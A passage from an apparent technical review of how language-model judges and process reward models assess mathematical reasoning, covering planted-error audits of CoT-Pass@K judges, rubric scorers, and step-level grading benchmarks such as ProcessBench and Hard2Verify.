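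A strict judge can still compare two models fairly if it is equally strict with both. Gemini rejected 17% of the valid solutions from Mang and colleagues' model, which was trained with rubric rewards, and 16% of those from the baseline, which was trained on final answers. It approved 1 of 153 flawed solutions from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 152 from the baseline, so if anything it was more lenient with the baseline.

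### Three smaller judges

Mang and colleagues also compared three small judges that could supply a reward during training. The task was to detect flawed correct solutions.

| Judge | What it does | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric scorer, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base | Gives 0 to 10 points using a rubric for the problem | 0.693 |
| Prompted verifier, Qwen3-4B | Says whether the solution is flawed, using the same prompt as Gemini | 0.549 |
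| Process reward model, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | Scores individual steps and the whole solution | 0.381 |

The 0.693 measures how well the small judges detected flawed solutions, while Gemini's 0.90 measures how well it identified valid ones. Gemini's 0.85 for flawed solutions is a closer comparison, but Gemini is a much larger model.

The rubric scorer and the process reward model return scores, so Mang and colleagues had to choose a cutoff below which a solution counts as flawed. They used the one that gave the best detection, which for both judges meant flagging anything short of full marks. This slightly favours these two judges over the verifier, whose yes-or-no output has no cutoff to adjust. Of the solutions that received full marks from the rubric scorer, 17.6% were flawed, compared with 98.2% of those that received zero.

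The rubric scorer may have done better than the verifier because it learned from Gemini's judgments, so its lead does not show how much the rubric itself helps. Mang and colleagues trained the scorer on scores from Gemini, which also wrote the rubrics, whereas they gave the verifier only a prompt. They acknowledge this problem and say that the comparison needed to settle it, with Gemini scoring solutions directly without rubrics, would have cost too much.

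### What a rubric or reference solution adds

A judge given only the problem and a solution has to work out what a valid argument requires. A problem-specific rubric states some of those requirements in advance. The template that Mang and colleagues gave Gemini uses the example of proving that four points form a square. It suggests 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for establishing the necessary properties and 3 for drawing the conclusion, whatever method the solution uses. A solution that shows only that the four sides are equal can't earn full marks, because a rhombus also has four equal sides. A similar criterion for the hyperbola problem, requiring an argument that covers every rhombus, would direct the judge to the base model's mistake.

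Mang and colleagues checked 1,320 of Gemini's rubric-based scores by hand and found 12 too high and 7 too low. This suggests that Gemini applies a rubric reliably, but a rubric can still omit a necessary step. Mang and colleagues also discarded problems where Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer, so the method has been tried only on problems that Gemini, which wrote the rubrics, could apparently solve.

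Reference solutions help in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested five models on school and textbook physics questions, and all five marked more accurately with the official solution. The average error of their combined marks fell from 12.7% to 8.3% of the marks available. But every model did worse with a false solution than with none, which suggests that the models follow the reference when it conflicts with the physics.

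The most favourable evidence for rubrics comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which reports that small, cheap judges gave exam answers the same scores as expensive ones when they had a rubric. Without one, scores rose and the judges diverged. This evidence has limited relevance to joint metrics because nearly all of the benefit came from the official answer in the rubric. In CoT-Pass@K, every solution that reaches the judge already has the right answer, so only the rubric's criteria for the steps can separate valid solutions from flawed ones.

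## Testing the judges with planted errors

A judge's approval rate on ordinary solutions is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance how many of the solutions are valid. In their September 2026 audit of CoT-Pass@K, Taşaltı and colleagues therefore damaged solutions on purpose and counted how many the judges still approved. They kept Wen and colleagues' prompt and three votes per solution, but for non-English problems they added a note telling the judge to ignore the solution's language.

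### Five versions of each solution

The audit started with 720 solutions that had correct answers. Two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, each produced 72 of them on each of five benchmarks: the AIME in three languages, the Turkish olympiad, and a set of Portuguese school exams. A program then made four damaged copies of each solution. Every wrong number it inserted was a slightly altered version of the correct one, for example with one added or two digits swapped.

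Three judges read all five versions: V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and the smaller 8B judge that Wen and colleagues used. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge approved by majority vote.

| Version | Edit | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 92.9% | 97.8% | 90.1% |
| Changed number | Alters one number in the middle and keeps the right answer | 93.1% | 98.2% | 91.9% |
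| Truncation | Deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and restates the right answer | 85.1% | 92.1% | 86.7% |
| Wrong answer | Alters only the final answer | 18.1% | 34.3% | 70.6% |
| Wrong answer throughout | Alters the answer everywhere it appears | 24.6% | 54.2% | 61.8% |

Only the top three rows apply directly to CoT-Pass@K, which sends the judge only solutions with correct answers. All three judges approved solutions with a changed number about as often as clean ones. For the two larger judges, the 95% intervals rule out a drop in approval of more than about 1.5 percentage points. Truncation lowered approval by only 3 to 8 points, although it left a visible break in the text.

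Some of the changed numbers may have done little harm. The median solution was 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long on four of the five benchmarks, and Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps depended on the changed number. Those steps still used the original value, so a human marker might treat the edit as a typo. The prompt includes an instruction to check computational accuracy, so a strict judge should reject even a typo. But approving a solution with a typo is a less serious failure than approving an argument that treats a rhombus as a square.

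### Agreement between the reasoning and the answer

The two wrong-answer versions help explain what the judges respond to. Suppose a solution derives 204 and the program changes only the final answer, to 206. The last line then contradicts the reasoning. If the program instead changes every 204 to 206, the contradiction disappears, but the step that first produces 206 is also wrong. A judge that checked the steps would have more errors to find in the second version, so it should not approve that version more often than the first.

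V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 both approved it more often, by 6.5 and 19.9 points, and paired tests on the same 720 solutions indicate that neither increase is likely to be due to chance. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that these two judges' verdicts depend mainly on whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer.

The conclusion fits Qwen3.6 better than V4-Flash. V4-Flash still rejected three quarters of the solutions that used a wrong answer throughout, so agreement between the reasoning and the answer was far from enough for approval. Its approval rate for these solutions was 68 points lower than for clean ones, where the reasoning and answer also agree, possibly because V4-Flash solves the problem itself and compares answers. Comparing answers doesn't help in CoT-Pass@K, where the judge sees only correct answers.

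The audit did not include a version with the wrong number throughout the reasoning and the right answer at the end. Such a version would have tested agreement more directly, and it would have resembled the solutions that are most important for a joint metric to reject.

Both judges were more lenient when the wrong answer was close to the right one. When the wrong answer ran throughout the solution, Qwen3.6 approved 71% of solutions whose answer was within 1% of the correct value and 26% of those whose answer was more than double it. V4-Flash approved 34% and 9%, respectively. The judges did not notice the changed number in the middle, whatever its size.

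Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found a similar dependence on stated answers in models that read a chain of thought to answer a question themselves. Removing the line that stated the answer made Qwen2.5-3B about 19 times less sensitive to damage near the end of the chain.

The original 8B judge, by contrast, approved 71% of solutions whose last line contradicted everything before it and 62% of those with the wrong answer throughout. It therefore showed no preference for internally consistent solutions and missed most wrong answers. A weak judge may be more likely to notice a wrong number when it appears in many places, but this is a guess. Taşaltı and colleagues did not study the judge's explanations and leave open whether it approves solutions for their form rather than their content.

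Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) provide some evidence for the latter in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. They asked models whether an answer was right, with and without showing them the reasoning behind it. Qwen3-8B, which is the same size and from the same family as the 8B judge, checked its own answers to 500 GSM8K questions. It had answered 30 of them wrong, and it approved 12 of those wrong answers when it saw only the answers and 26 when it also saw the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning sometimes helped stronger models. On a set of factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly approved 22.0% of all answers without the reasoning and 5.8% with it.

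### Why the gap shrank

If a judge approves nearly every solution with a right answer, CoT-Pass@64 must be close to pass@64. Missed errors could therefore partly explain why the gap shrank from 19.7 points for the older models to 4.1 for the newer ones. The newer models may also reason better, or may have more chances to get the one approval that each question needs.

The extra chances played a part. In 96 cases across the four older models and 122 questions, a model reached the right answer at least once but the judge approved none of its solutions. In 80 of those cases, at most eight of the model's 64 responses had the right answer. The newer models had 287 cases with at least 33 right answers, and the judge rejected every solution in only one of them.

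Comparing cases with similar numbers of right answers removes most of this effect. The results here are for Qwen3.6 as the judge.

| Right answers out of 64 | Measure | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Right-answer solutions approved | 23% | 66% |
| 1 or 2 | Cases with at least one approval | 24% | 68% |
| 33 to 64 | Right-answer solutions approved | 74% | 96% |
| 33 to 64 | Cases with at least one approval | 83% | 100% |

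The judge approved far more of the newer models' solutions in both groups, so extra chances explain only part of the change. Higher accuracy does not explain the rest. Two older models and one newer model all had a pass@64 of 59.4% on the Turkish olympiad, yet the older ones lost 43.8 and 46.9 points when the judge checked their reasoning, while the newer one lost 18.8. Model size does not explain it either. Among base models, the average gap was 15.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 20.5 for Qwen2.5-32B, and zero for Qwen3.5-9B.

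The audit cannot distinguish between the two remaining explanations, which are that the newer models reason better and that the judge misses their errors. Qwen3.6 rejected 38% of the older models' right-answer solutions, so it checks more than the answer. But it may catch crude flaws, such as an answer with no derivation, and still miss a wrong number in a long calculation. The planted errors show that it can overlook mistakes in the newer models' solutions, but not how many mistakes those solutions contain. Mathematicians could find out by marking a random sample of approved solutions from both generations.

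### Token limits on both sides

Readings that ran out of tokens account for little of the older models' gap. When Taşaltı and colleagues counted every unfinished reading as an approval, at least 15.2 of the 19.7 points remained. With three other judges, the original gap was 19.9 to 21.5 points, and 12.5 to 20.1 points remained.

For newer models judged by Gemma-4-26B, the limit may explain most of the gap. But it cannot explain the gap of 9.4 points (three questions out of 32) for the small model Gemma-4-E4B on the Turkish olympiad, because none of that model's responses hit the limit and at most 0.1% of Qwen3.6's evaluations of them did.

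A token limit on the model that solves the problems can even reverse a comparison. With a limit of 16,384 tokens and thinking mode off, the two Qwen3.5 models had an average pass@64 of 91.7% on the English AIME and 88.3% on the Turkish version of the same problems. Turning thinking mode on lowered the scores to 40.0% in English and 85.0% in Turkish. The English score fell further because the models wrote longer solutions and 86.7% of the English responses ran out of tokens, compared with 39.9% of the Turkish ones.

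Raising the limit to 65,536 tokens increased pass@1 on the English AIME from 10.5% to 75.4% for the 4B model and from 16.2% to 84.5% for the 9B model. The gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 also stayed at zero on the other three competition benchmarks. The judge rejected some solutions, but whenever a question had solutions with the right answer, it accepted at least one of them.

### Valid answers with invalid reasoning

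The audit's judges were all mid-sized or small, or at least well below the strongest models available. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested leading models on flaws that go beyond a changed number. They took school and competition problems with valid solutions and made 1,001 flawed versions that kept the original answer:

- 256 circular solutions, which assert the answer in elaborate language without deriving it
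- 258 with a missing premise, where the problem no longer contains a fact that the solution uses
- 228 with an essential step removed
- 259 with the steps in a random order

The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, using a marking guide and six examples. A grade of 3 meant the solution was flawless. Sun and colleagues tested nine models, and the table shows the two strictest and the three most lenient.

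| Model | Flawed solutions marked flawless |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 | 48.4% |
| OpenAI o1 | 74.8% |

Even the lowest rate would be a problem for CoT-Pass@K with many attempts. If a question has no valid solutions but 20 that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, a judge with an independent 16.6% chance of approving each one would give the question credit 97% of the time.

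Two control sets show that the models were not generally careless. They gave full marks to 90.5% to 96.6% of the original valid solutions, and to no more than 2.6% of solutions where both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the solutions with wrong answers, so the models might have recognized them by their style. Sun and colleagues therefore had it write 240 more in the style of the original solutions. The five models they retested caught 88.8% to 99.6% of these.

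Most models caught circular reasoning, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly when a step was missing. Some of these flaws are debatable. In one problem, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop and states that the two stops are 25 miles apart, without writing 40 − 15. DeepSeek R1 noticed the missing subtraction, called it minor and gave full marks, as some teachers would. A shuffled solution can also contain every step a proof needs. But the marking guide included an example of a shuffled solution that deserved only 1 point, so a model that excused the order was not following its instructions.

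#### The human comparison

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 people in the United States with at least a secondary education. Each person solved three grade-school word problems and graded nine solutions to other problems.

| Task | Human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 80.8% |
| Grading valid solutions | 83.1% |
| Grading solutions with wrong reasoning and wrong answers | 80.3% |
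| Grading solutions with wrong reasoning and right answers | 74.5% |

People correctly graded 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached right answers, only 6.3 points below their score for solving problems. Every model solved at least 94.7% of its problems, so even Claude Fable 5, which graded 83.4% of these flawed solutions correctly, had a gap of more than 11 points. It still graded more accurately than people did, even though its set also included harder competition problems. The participants were not trained markers, and like the models, they did little better than chance when a step was missing.

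#### How the right answer affects the verdict

Sun and colleagues tested whether a right answer causes a model to overlook bad reasoning. They took flawed solutions that four open models had approved and added 1 to each answer. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts changed. This shows that the answer affects the verdict, but not that the right answer had made the models miss the flaw, because a careful marker who had missed it for some other reason would also reject a wrong answer.

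The models' explanations provide more direct evidence. In many cases the model first solved the problem, confirmed that the answers matched, and then passed over the flaw or excused it. Another language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, sorted these explanations into types, but it agreed with human labels only about three quarters of the time, so exact proportions would be unreliable.

A model trained to score individual steps was also more likely to miss flawed reasoning when the final answer was right. The process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 67.8% of those with right answers.

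### Detecting an error and locating it

A judge can reject a flawed solution but blame a valid step. To measure this, *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) started from 450 solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model rewrote one step near the middle of each so that it no longer followed from the steps before it. Three judges then read the whole solution and either named the first bad step or reported that there was none. They also read the unaltered solutions.

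| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Exact step named | Unaltered solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

In 26% to 33% of the altered solutions, the judge reported an error but named the wrong step. Some of these were near misses, since 76% to 81% of the steps the judges named were within two steps of the altered one. Others were probably false alarms, given how often the same judges flagged solutions with no planted error. A metric that uses only a yes-or-no verdict counts a rejection as correct even when the judge named the wrong step.

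These judges caught errors much more often than those in the audit, in large part because they flagged more solutions whether or not they contained an error. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the detection rate leaves 34 points for GPT-4.1, 39 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 54 for o4-mini, compared with roughly zero for the changed numbers in the audit. The solutions were also far shorter than in the audit, with a median of 13 steps, and each edit broke the logic of a step. The prompt asked for the location of an error, which may have led the judges to expect one.

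When the judges saw only one step and the steps before it, their false alarm rates fell to between 10.4% and 29.6%, and they still caught 82.7% to 94.7% of the altered steps. Checking steps one at a time seems to help a judge tell good reasoning from bad. In this task, o4-mini was better at catching errors in steps with many mathematical symbols than in steps written mostly in words.

Missing steps were harder to judge than wrong ones. Mittal and Arike deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps and asked the three judges to score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of those steps gone, the judges still gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3. GPT-4.1, which saw the full solution and was told which steps were missing, gave a reference average of 2.2. Because this reference comes from a model rather than people, it is only a rough guide to how much the judges overrated the incomplete solutions.

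*LogicGraph* (2026) gives an example in which a solution to a logic puzzle combined two facts to reach a conclusion but left out the rule that connects them. A formal checker rejected the step, but the language model judges approved it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

### Limits of the audit and two proposed checks

Planting the errors with a program made the audit reproducible and avoided relying on another model to write them. But a changed digit doesn't resemble most flaws that models produce on their own, such as a general rule inferred from three cases. The judges rejected many of the older models' unedited solutions, so they may catch some other kinds of flaws even though they overlook changed numbers. All the solutions in the planted-error test also came from two models of the same family.

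The newer models in the audit had at most about 9 billion parameters, and none of the judges was a leading lab's flagship. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that a flagship judge would do better but would still approve many flawed solutions. The prompt may matter more than the judge's size. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared models' verdicts with human grades on competition proofs and found small open models at most about 10% less accurate than frontier models. With specialized prompts, Qwen3.5-35B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit used Wen and colleagues' general prompt, so its judges might have caught more of the planted errors with a better one.

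*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that reasoning models locate mistakes far better than GPT-4 did on BIG-Bench Mistake, an older test of error detection, and score close to the maximum on some of its tasks.

Taşaltı and colleagues propose two checks for any metric that relies on a judge. The first is to publish how the judge responds to solutions that have correct final answers but planted errors in the reasoning. Several hundred solutions are enough, and in the audit this test used about a sixth as many judge tokens as Qwen3.6 spent on the main comparison between older and newer models. The results must include the judge's approval rate for clean solutions, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted error. The same kind of test works outside mathematics, and *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) uses it for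 judges that check explanations of security flaws in code.

The second check is to report the metric next to the version without a judge, at more than one token limit and with thinking mode on and off. For CoT-Pass@K, this means also reporting pass@K for every model and benchmark. Readers can then see how much the judge changes the score and whether that change depends on how many tokens the model and the judge could use.

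## Grading a solution step by step

A judge that gives one verdict on a whole solution can overlook a wrong number among thousands of tokens. A step-level grader instead splits the solution into steps, decides whether each is valid, and combines those decisions into a verdict or score. Choices at all three stages affect the result.

### Splitting and labelling

The easiest way to divide a solution into steps is to have the model mark them. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 to put each step on its own line. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, told their models to start each step with a numbered heading.

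Solutions written without such instructions are harder to split into steps. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *ProcessBench* that some models broke their text into many short fragments, while others put several arguments in one paragraph. They had a language model redo the paragraph breaks and discarded any solution whose final answer changed.

The grader also needs a rule for steps that follow a mistake. The flawed rhombus solution, for example, splits into four steps:

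1. The diagonals of a rhombus are perpendicular and bisect each other.
2. Therefore ABCD is a square.
3. The diagonals cross at P = (a/2, a/2), which lies on the hyperbola.
4. Solving a²/4 = (6/5)(a²/4) − 24 gives a² = 480.

Step 1 is valid, and steps 2 and 3 are not. Step 4 is correct algebra applied to an invalid equation. Xie and colleagues tell their judge to assume that all earlier steps are correct, so it should accept step 4. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, count any step derived from a mistake as wrong, so their annotators would reject it. Zheng and colleagues' annotators look only for the first error and would stop at step 2. The solution contains an error under all three rules, but its share of valid steps is 50% under the first and 25% under the second.

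Some definitions of a correct step are useless for a joint metric. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) assumes that any solution with an incorrect step has a wrong answer, which rules out by definition any solution that reaches the right answer through a flawed step. Another common method, Monte Carlo labelling, has a model continue the solution several times from a given step and labels the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. The claim that ABCD is a square could get a good label this way, because a model did reach 480 from it.

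### Combining the labels

Many graders give each step a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. The table applies five rules to two invented ten-step solutions. The first has nine steps that score 0.99 and one step that scores 0.20. Every step in the second scores 0.90. A step counts as valid if it scores at least 0.5.

| Rule | One bad step | Ten fair steps | Joint metric, if the answer must also be right? |
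|---|---|---|---|
| All steps valid | Rejected | Accepted | Yes |
| Position of first error | The bad step | No error | Yes, if only "no error" earns credit |
| Lowest score | 0.20 | 0.90 | Yes, with a cutoff |
| Product of scores | 0.18 | 0.35 | Yes, with a cutoff, but it penalizes length |
| Average score | 0.91 | 0.90 | No |

The first three rules are nearly the same. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error and accepts the solution if no step scores that low. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) scores the whole solution by its lowest-scoring step, so a cutoff of 0.5 would accept the same solutions.

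Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores. If each score is the probability that its step is correct given the steps before it, the product is the probability that every step is correct. But a solution with 40 steps scored at 0.90 each gets only 0.015, far below the 0.18 of the short solution with a bad step.

Averaging can hide an invalid step. In the table, it ranks the solution with the bad step slightly higher, and a 40-step solution with one fatal error still has 97.5% valid steps. An average may be a reasonable basis for partial credit, but it can't show that the reasoning establishes the answer.

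The lowest-score rule can end up mostly checking the final answer again. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the step that states the final answer.

### How strictness compounds

When every step must pass, one false rejection is enough to fail a valid solution. If a grader wrongly rejects each valid step with probability e, and its errors are independent, it rejects a valid solution of n steps with probability

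1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 2% and n = 40, that is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

| Valid steps wrongly rejected | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 55% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% | 87% |

To keep false rejections of 40-step solutions below 5%, the grader could reject only about one valid step in 780.

Longer solutions therefore score worse even when their reasoning is equally good, which can distort a comparison between two models. The score also depends on how a solution is divided into steps. If the same argument were written as 10 long steps instead of 40 short ones, its risk of rejection would be 18% at the same error rate per step, although the grader is probably more likely to make a mistake on a longer step.

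False alarms can also make a grader look good at catching flaws. A grader that flags 2% of steps at random would reject 55% of flawed 40-step solutions without detecting any actual flaws.

In practice, a grader's errors on different steps are not independent, which reduces the share of valid solutions it rejects. Pandit and colleagues report the ordinary mean and the harmonic mean of GPT-5's accuracy on valid steps and its accuracy on invalid steps. Those means imply accuracies of 94.3% and 78.7%, though not which is which, so GPT-5 rejected at least 5.7% of valid steps. The solutions averaged about nine steps, and independent errors at that rate would lead it to reject 41% of valid nine-step solutions. The same calculation for whole solutions shows that it rejected at most 14% of valid ones. Its false rejections must cluster, perhaps because many occur on valid steps in solutions that also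 contain real errors.

### Corrected mistakes, slips and missing steps

A model may write x = 2, notice the mistake, and continue with x = 3. The finished argument can be valid, but the solution fails if every step must be valid. This is a serious problem for reasoning models, whose chains of thought often include abandoned attempts. *VersaPRM* (2025) allows a good step to correct an earlier mistake, but still doesn't count the mistake itself as a good step.

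Mang and colleagues' whole-solution judge avoids the problem by ignoring mistakes that the solution later corrects. A step grader could do the same by requiring only the steps that the answer depends on to be valid. That would excuse an abandoned attempt but not the claim that a rhombus is a square. The grader would then have to work out which steps depend on which, and it could get that wrong too.

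Graders must also decide how to count harmless slips. Lightman and colleagues had annotators label ambiguous steps as neutral, such as a technically valid step that is misleading or a poor suggestion, so that users of the data could decide later how to count them. When Zheng and colleagues trained a model on those labels, they counted neutral steps as correct. *VersaPRM* uses a much harsher rule, marking a step as bad if checking it takes extensive effort, even if everything in it is true. This rule mixes up readability with validity, though it may be sensible for a tutor.

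Missing steps are even harder to grade, because there is nothing to label, so the grader has to mark the next step as an error for not following from the earlier ones. In *ProcessBench*, a missing justification counts as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026), which trains a step grader with the help of the proof language Lean, marks the first unjustified step even if the step is true. This difference may explain most of its grader's shortfall on *ProcessBench*. At three points in one training run, the grader flagged a step too early 158, 236 and 379 times, which is consistent with learning the stricter rule. But the training data also changed during the run, and nobody has audited the early flags.

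Pandit and colleagues describe two gaps in proofs that an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted. In one, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim after proving it for only one input. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and left one out. Every sentence in such a proof can be true, so a grader that checks only the written statements may find no error.

### Three sets of human labels

Lightman and colleagues released the first large collection of step labels, PRM800K, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. The annotators knew the right answer but did not see a reference solution, and they usually stopped at the first bad step. To make each label more informative, the researchers mostly chose convincing solutions with wrong answers. Only 14.2% of the solutions reach the right answer, so the data contain few that do so through flawed reasoning.

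"Let's Verify Step by Step" tested a process reward model, trained on step labels, by having it choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. Its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers. This shows that step labels help a model find right answers, but not that the chosen solutions were valid, because only their final answers were checked.

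*ProcessBench* has much better coverage of solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Its 3,400 solutions come from twelve open models, and half of the solutions have right answers. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first error in each, and a solution stayed in the set only if three of up to five annotators agreed.

| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with an error |
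|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% |
| MATH (school competitions) | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% |

The true rates for these models may be higher, because Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions on which annotators could not agree, about 30% of the total, and annotators disagreed more often about solutions with errors. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the rise with difficulty matches what Lewkowycz and colleagues found for Minerva.

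*Hard2Verify* covers stronger models and harder problems. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, and annotators spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps. Most of the problems are open-ended, so they often have no short answer to check. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were valid, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were valid throughout. Of these two figures, a joint metric could use only the count of fully valid solutions.

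### Wrong steps behind right answers

Xie and colleagues sampled 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with thinking mode off. A language model that was given the right answer then judged each step. They report that in solutions that reached the right answer, 18.2% of the steps (350 of 1,928) were wrong.

That figure understates the problem for a joint metric. Half of the right-answer solutions, 194 of 388, contained at least one wrong step. The model scored about 39% when only the answer was graded and about 19% when every step also had to be valid. The solutions averaged only five steps. Since the judge was a model, some of the flagged steps may be valid. A judge that wrongly rejected 2% of valid steps would fail about 10% of valid five-step solutions.

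The same researchers' joint metric, the Faithful Reasoning Rate, is the share of attempts with a right answer and no wrong steps. It measures validity rather than faithfulness, despite its name. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B scored 13.3%, although 60.8% of its steps were correct. For one of the trained models, the researchers left out a response they could not split into steps, so the model's score was 10 successes in 29 attempts, or 34.5%. Counting that response as a failure would give 33.3%.

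Outside mathematics, *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) tested ten models on answering questions from supplied text. The questions were based on Wikipedia passages and on reading and logic exams. A step is unfaithful if the text neither supports nor implies it. Pairs of annotators labelled 2,044 steps in 437 solutions and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

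Pham and colleagues' 49.5% is the share of flawed solutions that had the right answer, not the share of right answers that had flawed reasoning. The equivalent figure in Xie and colleagues' sample is 25% (194 of the 785 solutions with a wrong step). Pham and colleagues also chose solutions on which three language model judges had disagreed, so their figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. It does show that a wrong step is weak evidence of a wrong answer on such questions, some of which have only a few possible answers.

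The largest gap between answers and reasoning comes from IneqMath, a benchmark of olympiad-level inequalities introduced in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark turns proofs into questions with short answers, such as finding the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. Trying a = b = 1 gives C = 2, which is right, but one test case can't show that the inequality always holds.

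One judge checks the answer. Four others read the whole solution, each looking for one kind of flaw: generalizing from examples, logical gaps, improper rounding, or arithmetic errors. A solution has to pass all five judges. This joint metric divides the grading by type of flaw instead of by step.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and no flaw found | Validity share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% |
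| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% |

Grok 3 mini beats o3 by a wide margin when only the answers are graded, but o3 is far ahead when the reasoning is checked too. A limit of 10,000 tokens lowered some models' scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 7.0% of the problems correctly under that limit, but in a later experiment it scored 43% on a sample of 40 problems with the reasoning checked. The limit can't explain Grok 3 mini's low share of valid solutions, because its answers were mostly right.

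The judges may explain part of it. On 80 solutions with human labels, the four flaw judges were right 91%, 96%, 96% and 71% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be right on only 60% of solutions, although one wrong verdict doesn't always change the outcome. The logical gap judge also penalizes omissions, which may count against OpenAI's models because they show users only a condensed version of their reasoning. Still, a single judge told to look for all the flaws agreed poorly with the human labels, so dividing the task helped.

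### How well models grade steps

Step-grading benchmarks usually report the harmonic mean of a grader's accuracy on valid and invalid items. A grader that approves everything scores zero. These are the scores on *Hard2Verify*, out of 100:

| Grader | Each step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
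| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

A joint metric needs only a verdict on the whole solution, which is easier for most graders because they don't have to locate the error. The weaker graders fail because they approve nearly every step. Success on easier material, such as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's score of 78.3 at finding the first error on *ProcessBench*, is a poor guide to performance on harder material. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer raised its step score from 61.5 to 74.6, while majority voting over short readings did little for the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

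Training labels strongly affect how well a process reward model grades steps. Zhang and colleagues trained similar models on different labels and tested them on *ProcessBench*. Monte Carlo labels for 860,000 solutions gave a score of 40.1, and a language model's labels for the same solutions gave 46.5. Human labels from PRM800K gave 56.5 with less than a third as many examples, although those labels were for different solutions.

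Small graders have improved slowly since then. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) adjusted the internal activations of Qwen3-8B while it checked solutions, and reached 72.3 on *ProcessBench*. With thinking mode on, the same method reached only 33.4 on *Hard2Verify*. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* still ranked a Qwen2.5-Math process reward model, from a family released in January 2025, best overall among those it compared on *ProcessBench*.

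Larger models do better on *GRACE*, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81.5 at labelling steps, GPT-5.4 78.5 and the open model Gemma-4-31B 77.5. These are ordinary F1 scores on deliberately difficult cases, so they aren't comparable with the *Hard2Verify* figures. Gemma's score fell to 68.8 when it wasn't given a list of error types.

Grading one step at a time does not always improve results. It lowered Gemma's score on *GRACE* from 77.5 to 67.3 but raised Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 75.6. Mittal and Arike's judges, however, raised far fewer false alarms when they saw only the step being graded and the steps before it.

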